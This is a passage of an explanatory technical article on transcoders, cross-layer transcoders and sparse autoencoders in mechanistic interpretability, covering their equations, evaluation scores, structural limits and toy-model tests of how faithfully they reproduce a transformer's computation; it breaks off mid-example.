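# Which transformer computations sparse replacement layers capture and which they miss

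## What sparse replacement layers are and how they are judged

A sparse replacement layer is a trained substitute for one layer of a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. The original layer mixes thousands of numbers at once, and a person can learn very little by looking at them. The substitute usually has many more units, but only a few are active on any given word, and a good share of those have a meaning that a person can recognise. For example, one unit in a substitute layer for the small model GPT-2 responds to Polish surnames. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain neural networks by their internal steps. They put these layers into a model in place of the originals and trace a prediction back through the active units. The resulting explanation covers only the parts of the original computation that the substitute reproduces.

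### Inside a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it holds a vector, a long list of numbers that starts out as an encoding of the token and its position. Each layer adds to that vector, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the starting encoding and everything earlier layers have added. This vector is called the residual stream. After the final layer, the model turns the last token's vector into one score (a logit) for each possible next token, and turns the scores into probabilities.

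Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). For token $t$ at layer $l$, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two updates as

$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}\big(x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)};\ x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,1:t)}\big)$$

$$x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\big)$$

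The first line is attention, the only place where information moves from one token to another. Several attention heads $h$ run in parallel, each with a QK circuit and an OV circuit. The QK ("query" and "key") circuit compares the current token's vector with the vectors of all tokens up to and including the current one, and produces a set of weights called the attention pattern. The OV ("output" and "value") circuit is a fixed matrix $W_{OV}$ that determines what the head carries over from the tokens it attends to. If $\alpha_{t,s}$ is the weight that token $t$ gives to token $s$, the head adds $\sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{t,s} W_{OV}\, x^{(s)}$ to the residual stream. This operation is linear once the weights are fixed, so all of a head's nonlinearity is in the QK circuit.

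The second line is the MLP. It processes each token separately, using information from other tokens only if attention has already brought it over. In its simplest form, it multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. The entries of the intermediate vector are the neurons. Each neuron has one direction it reads from the residual stream and one it writes back.

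### From neurons to sparse dictionaries

Explaining an MLP by noting what each neuron responds to has mostly been disappointing. Many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things, so a reader learns little from knowing that one is active. The standard explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more properties of its input than it has dimensions.

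When there are more properties than dimensions, their directions have to overlap, so a readout of one property also picks up some of the others. This interference causes little error as long as each property is rare, because two properties with overlapping directions seldom occur together. In the smallest case, a single number stores two properties, say one as positive values and the other as negative. Shi and colleagues note that as the properties get rarer, a decoder with a ReLU (a function that turns negative numbers into zero) recovers both almost perfectly, while any purely linear decoder leaves at least half of the variance of each unexplained.

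If that picture is right, the natural units are directions in the model's vector space, and they far outnumber the neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for them by learning a large dictionary of directions and rebuilding each vector as a sum of a few entries. Researchers have found many of these entries easy to interpret.

An SAE reconstructs the same vector that it reads, so it describes a state but not the step from one state to the next. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of an experiment on one input in which a feature for Polish surnames turns out to cause an SAE feature after an MLP. This result holds only for that input. It doesn't show whether English surnames would have the same effect, or whether the Polish feature is sometimes active without the later one. The SAE gives no general answer because the path between the two features runs through a very large number of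 neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

### The transcoder and its cross-layer version

The answer of Dunefsky and colleagues was to change the training target. Earlier work had proposed the idea, which they call a transcoder, without exploring it. A transcoder takes the MLP's input $x$ and predicts the MLP's output:

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad TC(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

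Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the direction that feature $i$ reads (its encoder), and column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that it writes (its decoder). There are usually far more features than dimensions in $x$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|\text{MLP}(x) - TC(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda_1 \|z(x)\|_1$$

The first term is the squared error against the MLP's true output. The second adds up the activations, so training can lower the loss by switching features off, and $\lambda_1$ sets how much accuracy to trade for sparsity. An SAE can use the same equations and penalty, but its first term compares the output with the SAE's own input.

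The change pays off when one traces influence from feature to feature. For feature $i$ at layer $l$ and feature $i'$ at a later layer $l'$, on the same token, the direct contribution of the first to the second is

$$z_i^{(l)} \cdot \big(f_{\text{dec}}^{(l,i)} \cdot f_{\text{enc}}^{(l',i')}\big)$$

The first factor depends on the prompt. The second is a dot product of two fixed directions, so it is the same for every prompt. This is the general information that the SAE could not supply.

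A transcoder of this kind serves one layer. Two years ago that was the whole method; since then much of the work has moved to the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built at Anthropic. A CLT feature still reads at one layer, but it writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and of all later ones. With $x^\ell$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ for the MLP's true output there, the equations are

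$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell\big), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU passes a value through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns zero. The loss covers all layers at once:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell\|\, a_i^\ell\big)$$

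$W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell$ is the concatenation of all the decoder vectors of feature $i$, and $c$ is a constant. Because tanh levels off, the penalty for a very strong activation is only slightly larger than for a moderately strong one, so the total penalty is closer to a count of active features than to a sum of their strengths.

CLTs write to several layers because models often repeat a computation across layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that per-layer transcoders gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each boosting the next. The CLT collapsed them into features at layer 1. This shortens the explanation but also gives the replacement a different causal structure from the original model.

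It is now less clear how much of this was necessary. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared neurons with transcoder features in a layer of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. The neurons were about as easy to interpret as the features at their strongest activations, but noticeably harder when weaker activations were included. The case against neurons therefore holds, but less broadly than the early work assumed. The paper also introduced the term "neuron feature" for a transcoder feature whose encoder and decoder directions nearly match those of a single neuron in the original MLP.

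### Two kinds of replacement model

There are two ways to use sparse layers trained for every MLP in a model, and results from one do not carry over to the other.

In the replacement model, every MLP output gives way to its sparse reconstruction and the model runs from start to finish with no correction. Attention runs as usual. Each head computes its own pattern from whatever the residual stream now contains, so an error in an early layer can change where later heads attend as well as what later MLPs receive. The sparse layers also meet inputs unlike those in their training data, which came from the intact model, and errors can compound from layer to layer. (Some researchers go further and replace attention too: *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) paired a sparse attention design with transcoders in a two-layer model.)

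Researchers build a local replacement model for a single prompt. They run the original model on that prompt and record the attention patterns, the denominators used to rescale vectors before each layer, and the difference between each MLP's true output and its sparse reconstruction. The local replacement model holds the patterns and denominators fixed and adds the differences back as constants.

Its outputs match those of the original exactly, but this is no evidence of quality. If the sparse layers had learned nothing, the constants would supply the whole output and it would still match. Ameisen and colleagues compare this model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and may diverge from it elsewhere. Testing whether the two models work by the same steps requires disturbing both in the same way and checking whether they respond alike. Ameisen and colleagues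 call the degree of agreement mechanistic faithfulness.

What the freezing buys is linearity. With attention patterns and denominators fixed, and with the sparse layers bridging the MLPs, each feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features. An attribution graph is a drawing of those contributions on one prompt. Its nodes are the token embeddings, the active features, the candidate output tokens, and the error nodes, one for every token and layer, which hold the recorded gaps. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has weight

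$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ sums over every linear route between the two, both straight along the residual stream and through the OV circuits of attention heads. Adding up the edges into a feature gives its input before the threshold. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace that reaches one stops there.

The first demonstration used the name of a made-up organisation. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model continues with "DAG". The graph has one path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for their initial letters to features that promote "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by shaping attention patterns. The graph would miss this effect because it includes what the attention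 heads carry (OV) but takes where they attend (QK) as given.

### The yardsticks

Sparsity is the easiest property to measure. L0 is the average number of features active per token. For a CLT, it usually counts features across all layers, so it isn't directly comparable with the L0 of a single-layer transcoder. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, allowed 360 active features per token in a 36-layer model, an average of 10 per layer, whereas Shabalin and Piotrowski trained single-layer transcoders with 64 active features per token.

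For accuracy at one layer, the common measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|y - \hat{y}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|y - \bar{y}\|^2}$$

Here $y$ is the MLP's true output, $\hat{y}$ the reconstruction, and $\bar{y}$ the average output over many tokens. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and one that always returns the average scores 1. Because both lengths are squared, small values understate the relative size of the error. Suppose the true output at some token is at a distance of 10 from the average, which gives a squared distance of 100. An FVU of 0.10 then means a squared error of 10, so the error vector has length $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$, about a third of the true output's distance from the average.

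Other measures are based on the model's predictions. Dunefsky and colleagues swap in one transcoder and record how much the model's next-token prediction loss increases. KL divergence compares the full probability distributions over the next token. It is $\sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$, where $P$ comes from the original model, $Q$ comes from the altered model, and $v$ ranges over the vocabulary. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Top-1 agreement, a cruder measure, is the share of prompts on which both models give the highest probability to the same token. It depends a lot on the choice of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original model completes correctly but with less than 80% confidence, to exclude tokens that are trivial to guess.

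One replacement layer can reconstruct an MLP's output less accurately than another and still better preserve the model's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons of each MLP and passed the result through one trained linear map. This gave a lower KL divergence than transcoders but a much higher FVU, so some of what a transcoder reconstructs has little effect on the model's predictions.

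The remaining two scores come from attribution graphs. Both are computed by taking the absolute value of every edge and rescaling so that the edges into each node sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its rescaled edges, and if $\hat{A}$ is the matrix of these edges, $(I - \hat{A})^{-1} - I$ gives the total strength of all paths between any two nodes. Every path into the output starts either at a token embedding or at an error node. The replacement score is the share of total path strength into the output that comes from paths starting at embeddings, which never pass through an error node. The completeness score is more lenient. It averages the share of each node's direct input that comes from non-error nodes, with more weight for nodes that matter more to the output.

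The replacement and completeness scores differ even in a graph with a single feature. Suppose the output draws 80% of its input from the feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature draws half of its input from a token and half from another error node. Only the path from the token through the feature to the output avoids error nodes, so the replacement score is that path's strength, 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Completeness averages the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, which is 0.8 for the output and 0.5 for the feature. With weights of 1 and 0.8, the average is about 0.67. Longer chains widen the difference because the replacement score shrinks at every step where an error node contributes.

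Both scores are computed from the local replacement model, so they can stay high even when the difficult part of a task is working out where to attend. They also depend on how many features are active. Of the four CLTs that Zhuo and colleagues compared, the one with the worst FVU had the second-best replacement score. They attribute this to its larger number of active features (452 per token, compared with 360 or fewer in the others).

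### What an average leaves open

All of these numbers are averages over tokens or prompts, and FVU is often averaged over layers too, so a low average error doesn't show which computations were lost. In one CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained, the overall FVU was about 28%, but individual layers ranged from under 4% to over 40%. Errors can be just as uneven across tokens. If a thousand tokens have MLP outputs equally far from the average, an FVU of 0.10 could mean that every output is reconstructed with an error about a third as long as the centred output. It could also mean that 900 are reconstructed perfectly and the other 100 are reconstructed no better than if the substitute had returned the average output. Those 100 might be the answers to sums, or the tokens where the model was keeping count of something. Even at a single token, the error may lie in directions that no later layer reads,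 or it may be in the part of the output that carried the answer.

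## What the design of a replacement layer rules out

Some of this unevenness follows from the equations alone. A transcoder feature applies one threshold to one weighted sum. It reads and writes at a single token position, and training lets only a few features be active there. Each restriction makes some computations difficult or impossible. A restriction matters only where the original MLP doesn't share it, because the transcoder must then reach the same output some other way or leave an error.

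### Sums and the parallelogram constraint

Take the prompt "1+4=" and suppose attention has copied information about both numbers to the "=" token. The vector there is then a sum of a part that depends on the first number $a$, a part that depends on the second number $b$, and a part that stays the same. A feature's input before the threshold has the same form:

$$h(a,b) = p(a) + q(b) + c$$

Here $p(a)$ is what the feature's encoder picks up from the first number and $q(b)$ what it picks up from the second. Training can set these values freely for each number, but it can't make $p$ depend on $b$. It follows that

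$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

because both sides contain $p(1)$, $p(2)$, $q(3)$, $q(4)$ and $2c$. If the feature is active on 1+4 and on 2+3, both terms on the left exceed its threshold $\theta$. The right side then exceeds $2\theta$, so at least one of its terms must exceed $\theta$ as well. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. A feature for "the sum is 5" would also have to be active on 1+3 or on 2+4, where the sums are 4 and 6. (The equality is exact only if attention patterns and rescaling denominators are the same on all four prompts.)

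Suppose the threshold is 3, with $p(1)=3$, $p(2)=1$, $q(3)=3$, $q(4)=1$ and $c=0$. The feature's total is 4 on both correct pairs, 6 on 1+3 and 2 on 2+4, so it is wrongly active on 1+3. Changing the weights can't fix this while the correct pairs stay at 4, because the totals for the two wrong pairs must then add up to 8. Pushing 1+3 below 3 lifts 2+4 above 5, which makes the feature wrongly active on 2+4 instead.

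The same reasoning gives a stricter result. Two different pairs with the same sum differ in both numbers, so exchanging their second numbers always produces pairs with other sums. A feature that is active only when the sum is 5 can therefore be active on just one pair. A single pair is easy: set $p(1)=1$ and $q(4)=1$, everything else to 0, and the threshold to 1.5. A general "sum is 5" feature then takes two steps, with one layer of features for single pairs and a later feature that collects them. Each final digit of a sum arises from ten pairs of final digits, so a full table takes 100 features. A table of whole two-digit numbers would take 10,000. (Researchers have found lookup features of this sort in real models.)

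The constraint mostly does not apply to factual recall. For example, a feature might need to be active when the subject is any of a hundred basketball players and the text asks for a sport. Swapping the players in two of these cases gives two more cases in which the feature should be active. If the players' vectors share a direction, one feature can cover all of them. A lookup on a single token is even simpler because it has only one variable.

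Ameisen and colleagues point out that the constraint also applies to the neurons of the original MLP, which likewise apply a nonlinearity to a sum of inputs. This is true of one neuron but not of a whole layer. Suppose the vector at "=" has a direction along which one can read off $s = a+b$. Three neurons with opposite signs in their output weights can then compute

$$\text{ReLU}(s-4) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(s-5) + \text{ReLU}(s-6)$$

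which is 1 at $s=5$ and 0 at every other whole number. At $s=15$ the neurons stand at 11, 10 and 9, and their contributions cancel. A transcoder could copy this, but it would have to keep strongly active features around just to cancel each other. To cover every sum from 0 to 18 in this way, it would need up to nineteen features active at once, where a lookup table needs one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the lookup table even if the original layer works by cancellation.

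The proof doesn't cover gated MLPs, which many current models use. A gated neuron passes one weighted sum through a nonlinearity and multiplies the result by another weighted sum. For example, it can compute $\text{ReLU}(s-4)\cdot(6-s)$, which is positive at $s=5$ and at no other whole number. Transcoder features have no such product, so in these models the constraint applies to the transcoder but not to the MLP it replaces.

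### One token position

A transcoder works on one token at a time, as does the MLP it replaces, so the swap removes no ability from the model. But this restriction makes the explanation worse, as Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) show in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

Given the text "Anna is in Rome. Ben is in Oslo. Anna is in", one head at the last token might give a weight of 0.9 to "Rome" and 0.1 to "Oslo". In the attribution graph, the edge from the "Rome" features to the output contains the 0.9 as a constant. If the last sentence were about Ben, the head would put most of its weight on "Oslo". But the graph has no path from the second "Anna" to the 0.9, so it doesn't show why the head attended to "Rome".

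The reason lies in a different kind of arithmetic from the one features do. Before the head turns its scores into weights, the score between a current token with vector $x_q$ and an earlier token with vector $x_k$ is

$$\text{score} = x_q^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, x_k$$

An attention score is a product of two vectors from two positions, so a head can tell matching names from mismatched ones in one step. Suppose the score is 1 when the names match and 0 when they don't. The two matches (Anna with Anna, Ben with Ben) then add up to 2 and the two mismatches to 0. A weighted sum of the two names would give the matches and the mismatches the same total, because each name appears once in each position in both cases. So even if both names were on one token, no single transcoder feature could be active on both matches and on neither mismatch.

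Features in a replacement layer sometimes cannot capture the distance between tokens at all. Kamath and colleagues note that many models encode position by applying different query and key transformations at each position. The distance then affects the attention score but is not in the residual stream, from which features are computed.

A graph edge also doesn't show which heads carried the information, because it adds up every route. If a model has 16 heads per layer and two features are ten layers apart, a route can pass through any one head or skip attention at each layer. That makes $17^{10}$ routes, about two trillion, before counting the tokens in between. The usual checks don't expose the gap either. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed features in the original model to test their graphs, they held the attention patterns at their unperturbed values. Kamath and colleagues write that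 the omission makes the graphs useless on many prompts, and they have developed a way to trace attention scores back to pairs of features.

### Counts, angles and other continuous quantities

Counts and angles vary by degrees, unlike whether a token is "Rome". A sparse layer has to describe them with features that are each either off or active to some strength along a fixed direction.

Suppose the quantity is an angle and the model stores it as a point on a circle of radius 1. If only one feature may be active at a time, each of $n$ evenly spaced features covers an arc, and the largest error is $\sin(\pi/n)$. This error is 0.71 with 4 features, 0.38 with 8 and 0.13 with 24. For large $n$ it is close to $\pi/n$, so reducing it tenfold takes about ten times as many features. If an output depends jointly on two such quantities, dividing each into 24 ranges gives 576 combinations. If the output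 depends on their difference, the parallelogram constraint applies again and each feature can cover only one combination.

This growth isn't inevitable, because more than one feature can be active at a time. Four features pointing up, down, left and right reproduce every point on the circle exactly, with at most two active at once. But the penalty on summed activations rewards using more. With exact reconstruction and the best choice of activations, the average sum is 1.27 with 4 features, 1.05 with 8 and 1.01 with 24, so extra features keep lowering the loss slightly after reconstruction is perfect. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, saw this when they trained SAEs on points from a circle. As they added features, each was active on a shorter arc, which is usually called tiling, and the loss fell slowly until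 it levelled off with dozens of features on the circle.

Michaud and colleagues also found that tiling didn't occur when the points' distances from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2. The loss stopped improving at about two features per dimension. This is likely because each feature has a single threshold, so it can't mark out a fixed range of angles across these distances. A feature with a threshold of 0.9, for example, is active within 26 degrees of its direction at radius 1, within 63 degrees at radius 2, and nowhere at radius 0.5. The researchers consider varying distances more realistic and call them probably the strongest argument against their worry about tiling.

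Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish tiling from "capture", where a small fixed group of features spans the whole curve and the same group is active for every value. They prove that capture is possible if the dictionary contains such a group and its directions overlap little enough. On artificial data with known curves and surfaces, capture was best when about four features could be active per input, and got worse with fewer or more. They then trained five types of SAE on one layer of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B, and found no compact groups. Reconstruction of quantities such as temperature, age and colour kept improving as more features were used, well past the number that capture would need. For years, most of the SAEs had some features that were active at ten-year intervals and others that tracked the decade. This result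 for SAEs applies to transcoders only to the extent that the same sparsity pressure acts on both.

Tiling doesn't need one feature per value, because neighbouring features can represent a value together. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found ten overlapping features that cover character counts up to 150, with two or three active at a time. Tiling does require the model to store the quantity on a curve, because along a straight line, a feature that is active at one value is also active at every value on one side of it.

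When many features tile one continuous quantity, fewer may be left for other properties of the data. Michaud and colleagues assume that the $i$-th most common property occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on a continuous quantity falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when $n$ features cover it. If $\beta < \alpha$, the number of distinct properties that a dictionary of $N$ features captures grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. In one simulation with a single, very common continuous quantity, a dictionary of 100 million features captured only 3 million properties. Michaud and colleagues don't claim that real dictionaries are in this regime, but any that are would miss rare properties, including obscure facts.

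None of this pressure acts on the original MLP, which pays no penalty for active neurons. Nor does the MLP share a further limit, set out by Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*. Close to any given input, the set $A$ of active features stays the same, and a small change $\delta x$ in the input changes the transcoder's output by

$$\sum_{i \in A} f_{\text{dec}}^{(i)}\,\big(f_{\text{enc}}^{(i)} \cdot \delta x\big)$$

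A replacement layer with 64 active features can respond to at most 64 independent directions of change in its input, which has thousands of dimensions. It can't reproduce an MLP that transforms many parts of its input at once unless many more features are active. Lindsey and colleagues think this kind of transformation is common. They think a lookup table for addition is accurate in a sense but misses the geometry in which the model stores numbers, and that a transcoder that captured everything would probably need an astronomical number of features. They tried a sparse layer in which each active unit applies a whole matrix. On the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, their smallest versions had a better trade-off between error and sparsity than transcoders trained with 1,024 times the compute. These preliminary results suggest that much of the transcoder's error comes from its form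 and not from a lack of training.

### The expected order of difficulty

Together, these arguments suggest an order, from the computations a sparse MLP replacement should capture most easily to one it can't express at all.

| Computation | What the sparse layer needs | Does the original MLP have the same limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup on one token | One feature per token or group of tokens | No special limit on either |
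| Fact from a subject and a relation | One feature per answer, if the subjects share a direction | No special limit on either |
| Sum of two digits | One feature per pair, then a second step | A single plain neuron does; a whole layer or a gated neuron can avoid it |
| Count, angle or date | More features for more precision, if training leads to tiling | No |
| Comparison of two counts | One feature per pair of ranges, then a second step | Only in part, as with sums |
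| Choice of where to attend | Nothing that an MLP replacement can supply | Yes, attention does this work |

This hypothesis predicts which computations lose most at a given dictionary size. Except in the last row, a large enough dictionary could cover any of them. The hypothesis assumes that the computations are equally common in the training data. A dictionary of limited size may have no feature for an obscure fact but all 100 features for the final digits of sums, so a common sum could survive the substitution better than a rare fact.

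## Tests on small models whose true computation is known

Tests on language models can only partly confirm the expected order of difficulty. A replacement layer with low error may reach the right output by the wrong steps, and nobody knows the right steps to check it against. Several groups have therefore used small models or artificial data for which they know the ground truth. These tests can prove that a failure is possible and show what causes it, but not how often it occurs in language models, whose data and computations are far more varied.

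### Recovering known neurons

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer language model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Its MLPs are unusually wide, and only a few neurons contribute to each output:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\ \text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x)\big)$$

TopK keeps the $K$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. In the main model, each layer has 8,192 neurons, the residual stream has 256 dimensions, and $K$ is 8. Row $i$ of $V_{\text{in}}$ is the key of neuron $i$ (the direction it reads), and column $i$ of $V_{\text{out}}$ is its value (the direction it writes). Every output is therefore a weighted sum of at most eight known values, which is exactly the form in which a sparse dictionary represents outputs. The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. For example,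 one responds to planning verbs such as "brainstorm", and another responds to the moral at the end of a story.

The researchers trained a transcoder on the middle layer's MLP and an SAE on the same MLP's output, each with 8,192 features and 8 active per token. To score them, the researchers used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. For each true vector $u_i$ they took the closest learned vector $r_j$, then averaged over all $N$ true vectors:

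$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \cos(u_i, r_j)$$

The comparison used the mean maximum cosine similarity. It was repeated at other sparsity levels and with two other training schemes: BatchTopK, which picks the most active features over a whole batch of tokens, and Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size.

| Sparsity of the trained layer | Transcoder encoder against true keys | Transcoder decoder against true values | SAE decoder against true values |
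|---|---|---|---|
| 8 active | 0.564 | 0.709 | 0.464 |
| 4 active | 0.493 | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| 16 active | 0.593 | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK, 8 | 0.564 | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka, 8 | 0.422 | 0.559 | 0.365 |

The transcoder scores highest in every row, including those where its sparsity rule differs from the MLP's. But random directions would score about 0.24, because the score uses the best match among 8,192 candidates in 256 dimensions. The SAE is closer to this baseline than to full recovery. The transcoder is also far from full recovery, since its cosine of 0.564 corresponds to an angle of 56 degrees. The same transcoder had a normalised squared error of less than 1%, although copying the MLP's own weights would have brought the error to zero. Part of the gap in recovery may come from rarely active neurons, which count as much as common ones in the score but hardly affect the training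 loss.

### Why an SAE misses a solution within its reach

The SAE failed even though setting its decoder to $V_{\text{out}}$ would have given it the right dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the training target. An SAE can reach a low error with directions that are geometrically convenient but that the MLP doesn't use, whereas a transcoder also has to learn which inputs activate each direction.

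The SAE's decoder can represent the true solution, but its encoder may not be able to. The encoder receives only the output and must identify, with one matrix multiplication, which eight of 8,192 overlapping directions make it up, despite the interference between them. With such an encoder, the true dictionary may produce a larger error than a wrong one whose active directions are easier to identify.

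Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, tested the encoder separately on artificial data. With about 3,000 true directions, a standard SAE learned the dictionary almost perfectly (a cosine of 0.98), but its activations correlated with the true ones at only 0.83. Solving for the best activations on each input, with the dictionary unchanged, raised the correlation to 0.98. With about 12,000 directions, the learned dictionary was poor, and solving for the activations barely helped. The researchers then used this slower procedure in place of the encoder throughout training and made some smaller changes. They recovered nearly everything in all 16 of their settings, which shows that the data contained enough information to find the true dictionary.

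SAEs also tend to miss rare directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four types of SAE on mixtures of 3,200 known directions, some far rarer than others, and gave them the correct dictionary size and sparsity. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three found only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth found 43%. The directions they found were almost exclusively the most common ones. Transcoders also train on squared error, so they probably have a similar bias towards common computations.

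A wrong dictionary can have a lower loss than the correct one. Suppose an input is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, and only one feature may be active. A dictionary with the two correct directions leaves a squared error of 1, while a feature that points halfway between them leaves no error. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built an SAE with the correct features and found that trained SAEs with badly mixed features had lower error than it did whenever L0 was below the true number of active features, which is unknown for a language model.

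Training may not find the dictionary that minimises the loss, even when that dictionary is itself wrong. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports 200 runs on nested features, where one feature occurs only together with another. No run fully recovered the features or produced the merged features that theory predicts for the simplest case, although reconstruction was nearly perfect.

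The Sparse Transformer is a favourable case for transcoders because its MLPs, unlike ordinary ones, are as sparse as the layers that replace them. The researchers also compressed the middle MLP into an ordinary one with 1,024 neurons, each of which mixed roughly 150 of the original neurons. A harder test would be to train a transcoder on this compressed layer and check whether it recovers the original neurons. The model is also unsuitable for comparing how well transcoders capture factual recall and arithmetic, since it is too small to hold much world knowledge and was trained only on children's stories.

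### A memorised input in a single layer

In the Sparse Transformer the transcoder's directions were inaccurate. It can also learn a step that the original layer doesn't have at all, as Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, showed at Anthropic with a much simpler layer. (Olah describes the note as very preliminary and asks readers to treat its claims with low confidence.) The layer returns the absolute value of each entry in a vector, which takes two neurons per entry:

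$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

In the training data, each entry is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data finds almost exactly these two features for each entry.

Olah then repeated one input, $p = (1,1,1,0,0,\dots)$, until it made up 5% of the data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that recognises $p$ and writes $p$:

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

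The original layer treats the three entries separately and has no special unit for $p$. But with the extra feature, the transcoder needs only one active feature on this input instead of three. The ordinary features for the three entries also shifted so that they were no longer active on $p$. Olah found that the effect requires both repeated data and a penalty on active features, and that its strength depends on the product of the two.

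The output is correct on $p$ itself, so reconstruction error there can't reveal the problem, but a small change to the input can. If $\lambda = 1$, $b = 2$ and the first entry drops from 1 to 0.7, the original layer returns 0.7, 1 and 1 for the three entries. The extra feature's input becomes $2.7 - 2 = 0.7$, so that feature alone returns 0.7 for all three.

The Jacobian, a table of how strongly each output responds to a small change in each input, captures this difference. Olah added a penalty on the gap between the two Jacobians:

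$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{Transcoder}}\|_F^2$$

This removed the memorised feature, though the ordinary features for those three entries remained slightly off. Olah doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, its Jacobian will contain side effects that a good explanation should leave out. (Shabalin and Piotrowski have since compared Jacobians for transcoders of Google's Gemma 3 models.)

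Language models meet both of Olah's conditions, since their training text contains many repeated passages and their transcoders are trained for sparsity. But the models themselves memorise some passages, and in those cases a transcoder feature for the passage is correct. It is similarly unclear whether a lookup feature for a common sum reflects the model's own computation, since the transcoder may have added it only to use fewer active features.

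### A missing step between two layers

Olah thought that a transcoder's computation could differ from the model's only to a limited extent, because it has to match the model after every layer. He compared this to two sorting algorithms that must hold the same data in memory after each operation, and so are probably the same algorithm. The constraint is weaker for a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which can match a late layer's output using features that read their input at an early layer.

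Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, demonstrated the consequence with a model whose weights they set by hand. It has two MLP layers and no attention. Its four inputs $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are each 1 or −1, and it computes whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The first layer compares the pairs:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

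The second layer combines the results:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If $a=1$ and $b=-1$, then $e$ is 1 and $f$ is 0. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, $e$ and $f$ are both 0. The sum $e+f+g+h$ therefore counts the pairs that differ, and $i$ is 1 only when both pairs differ. Each value has its own direction in the residual stream.

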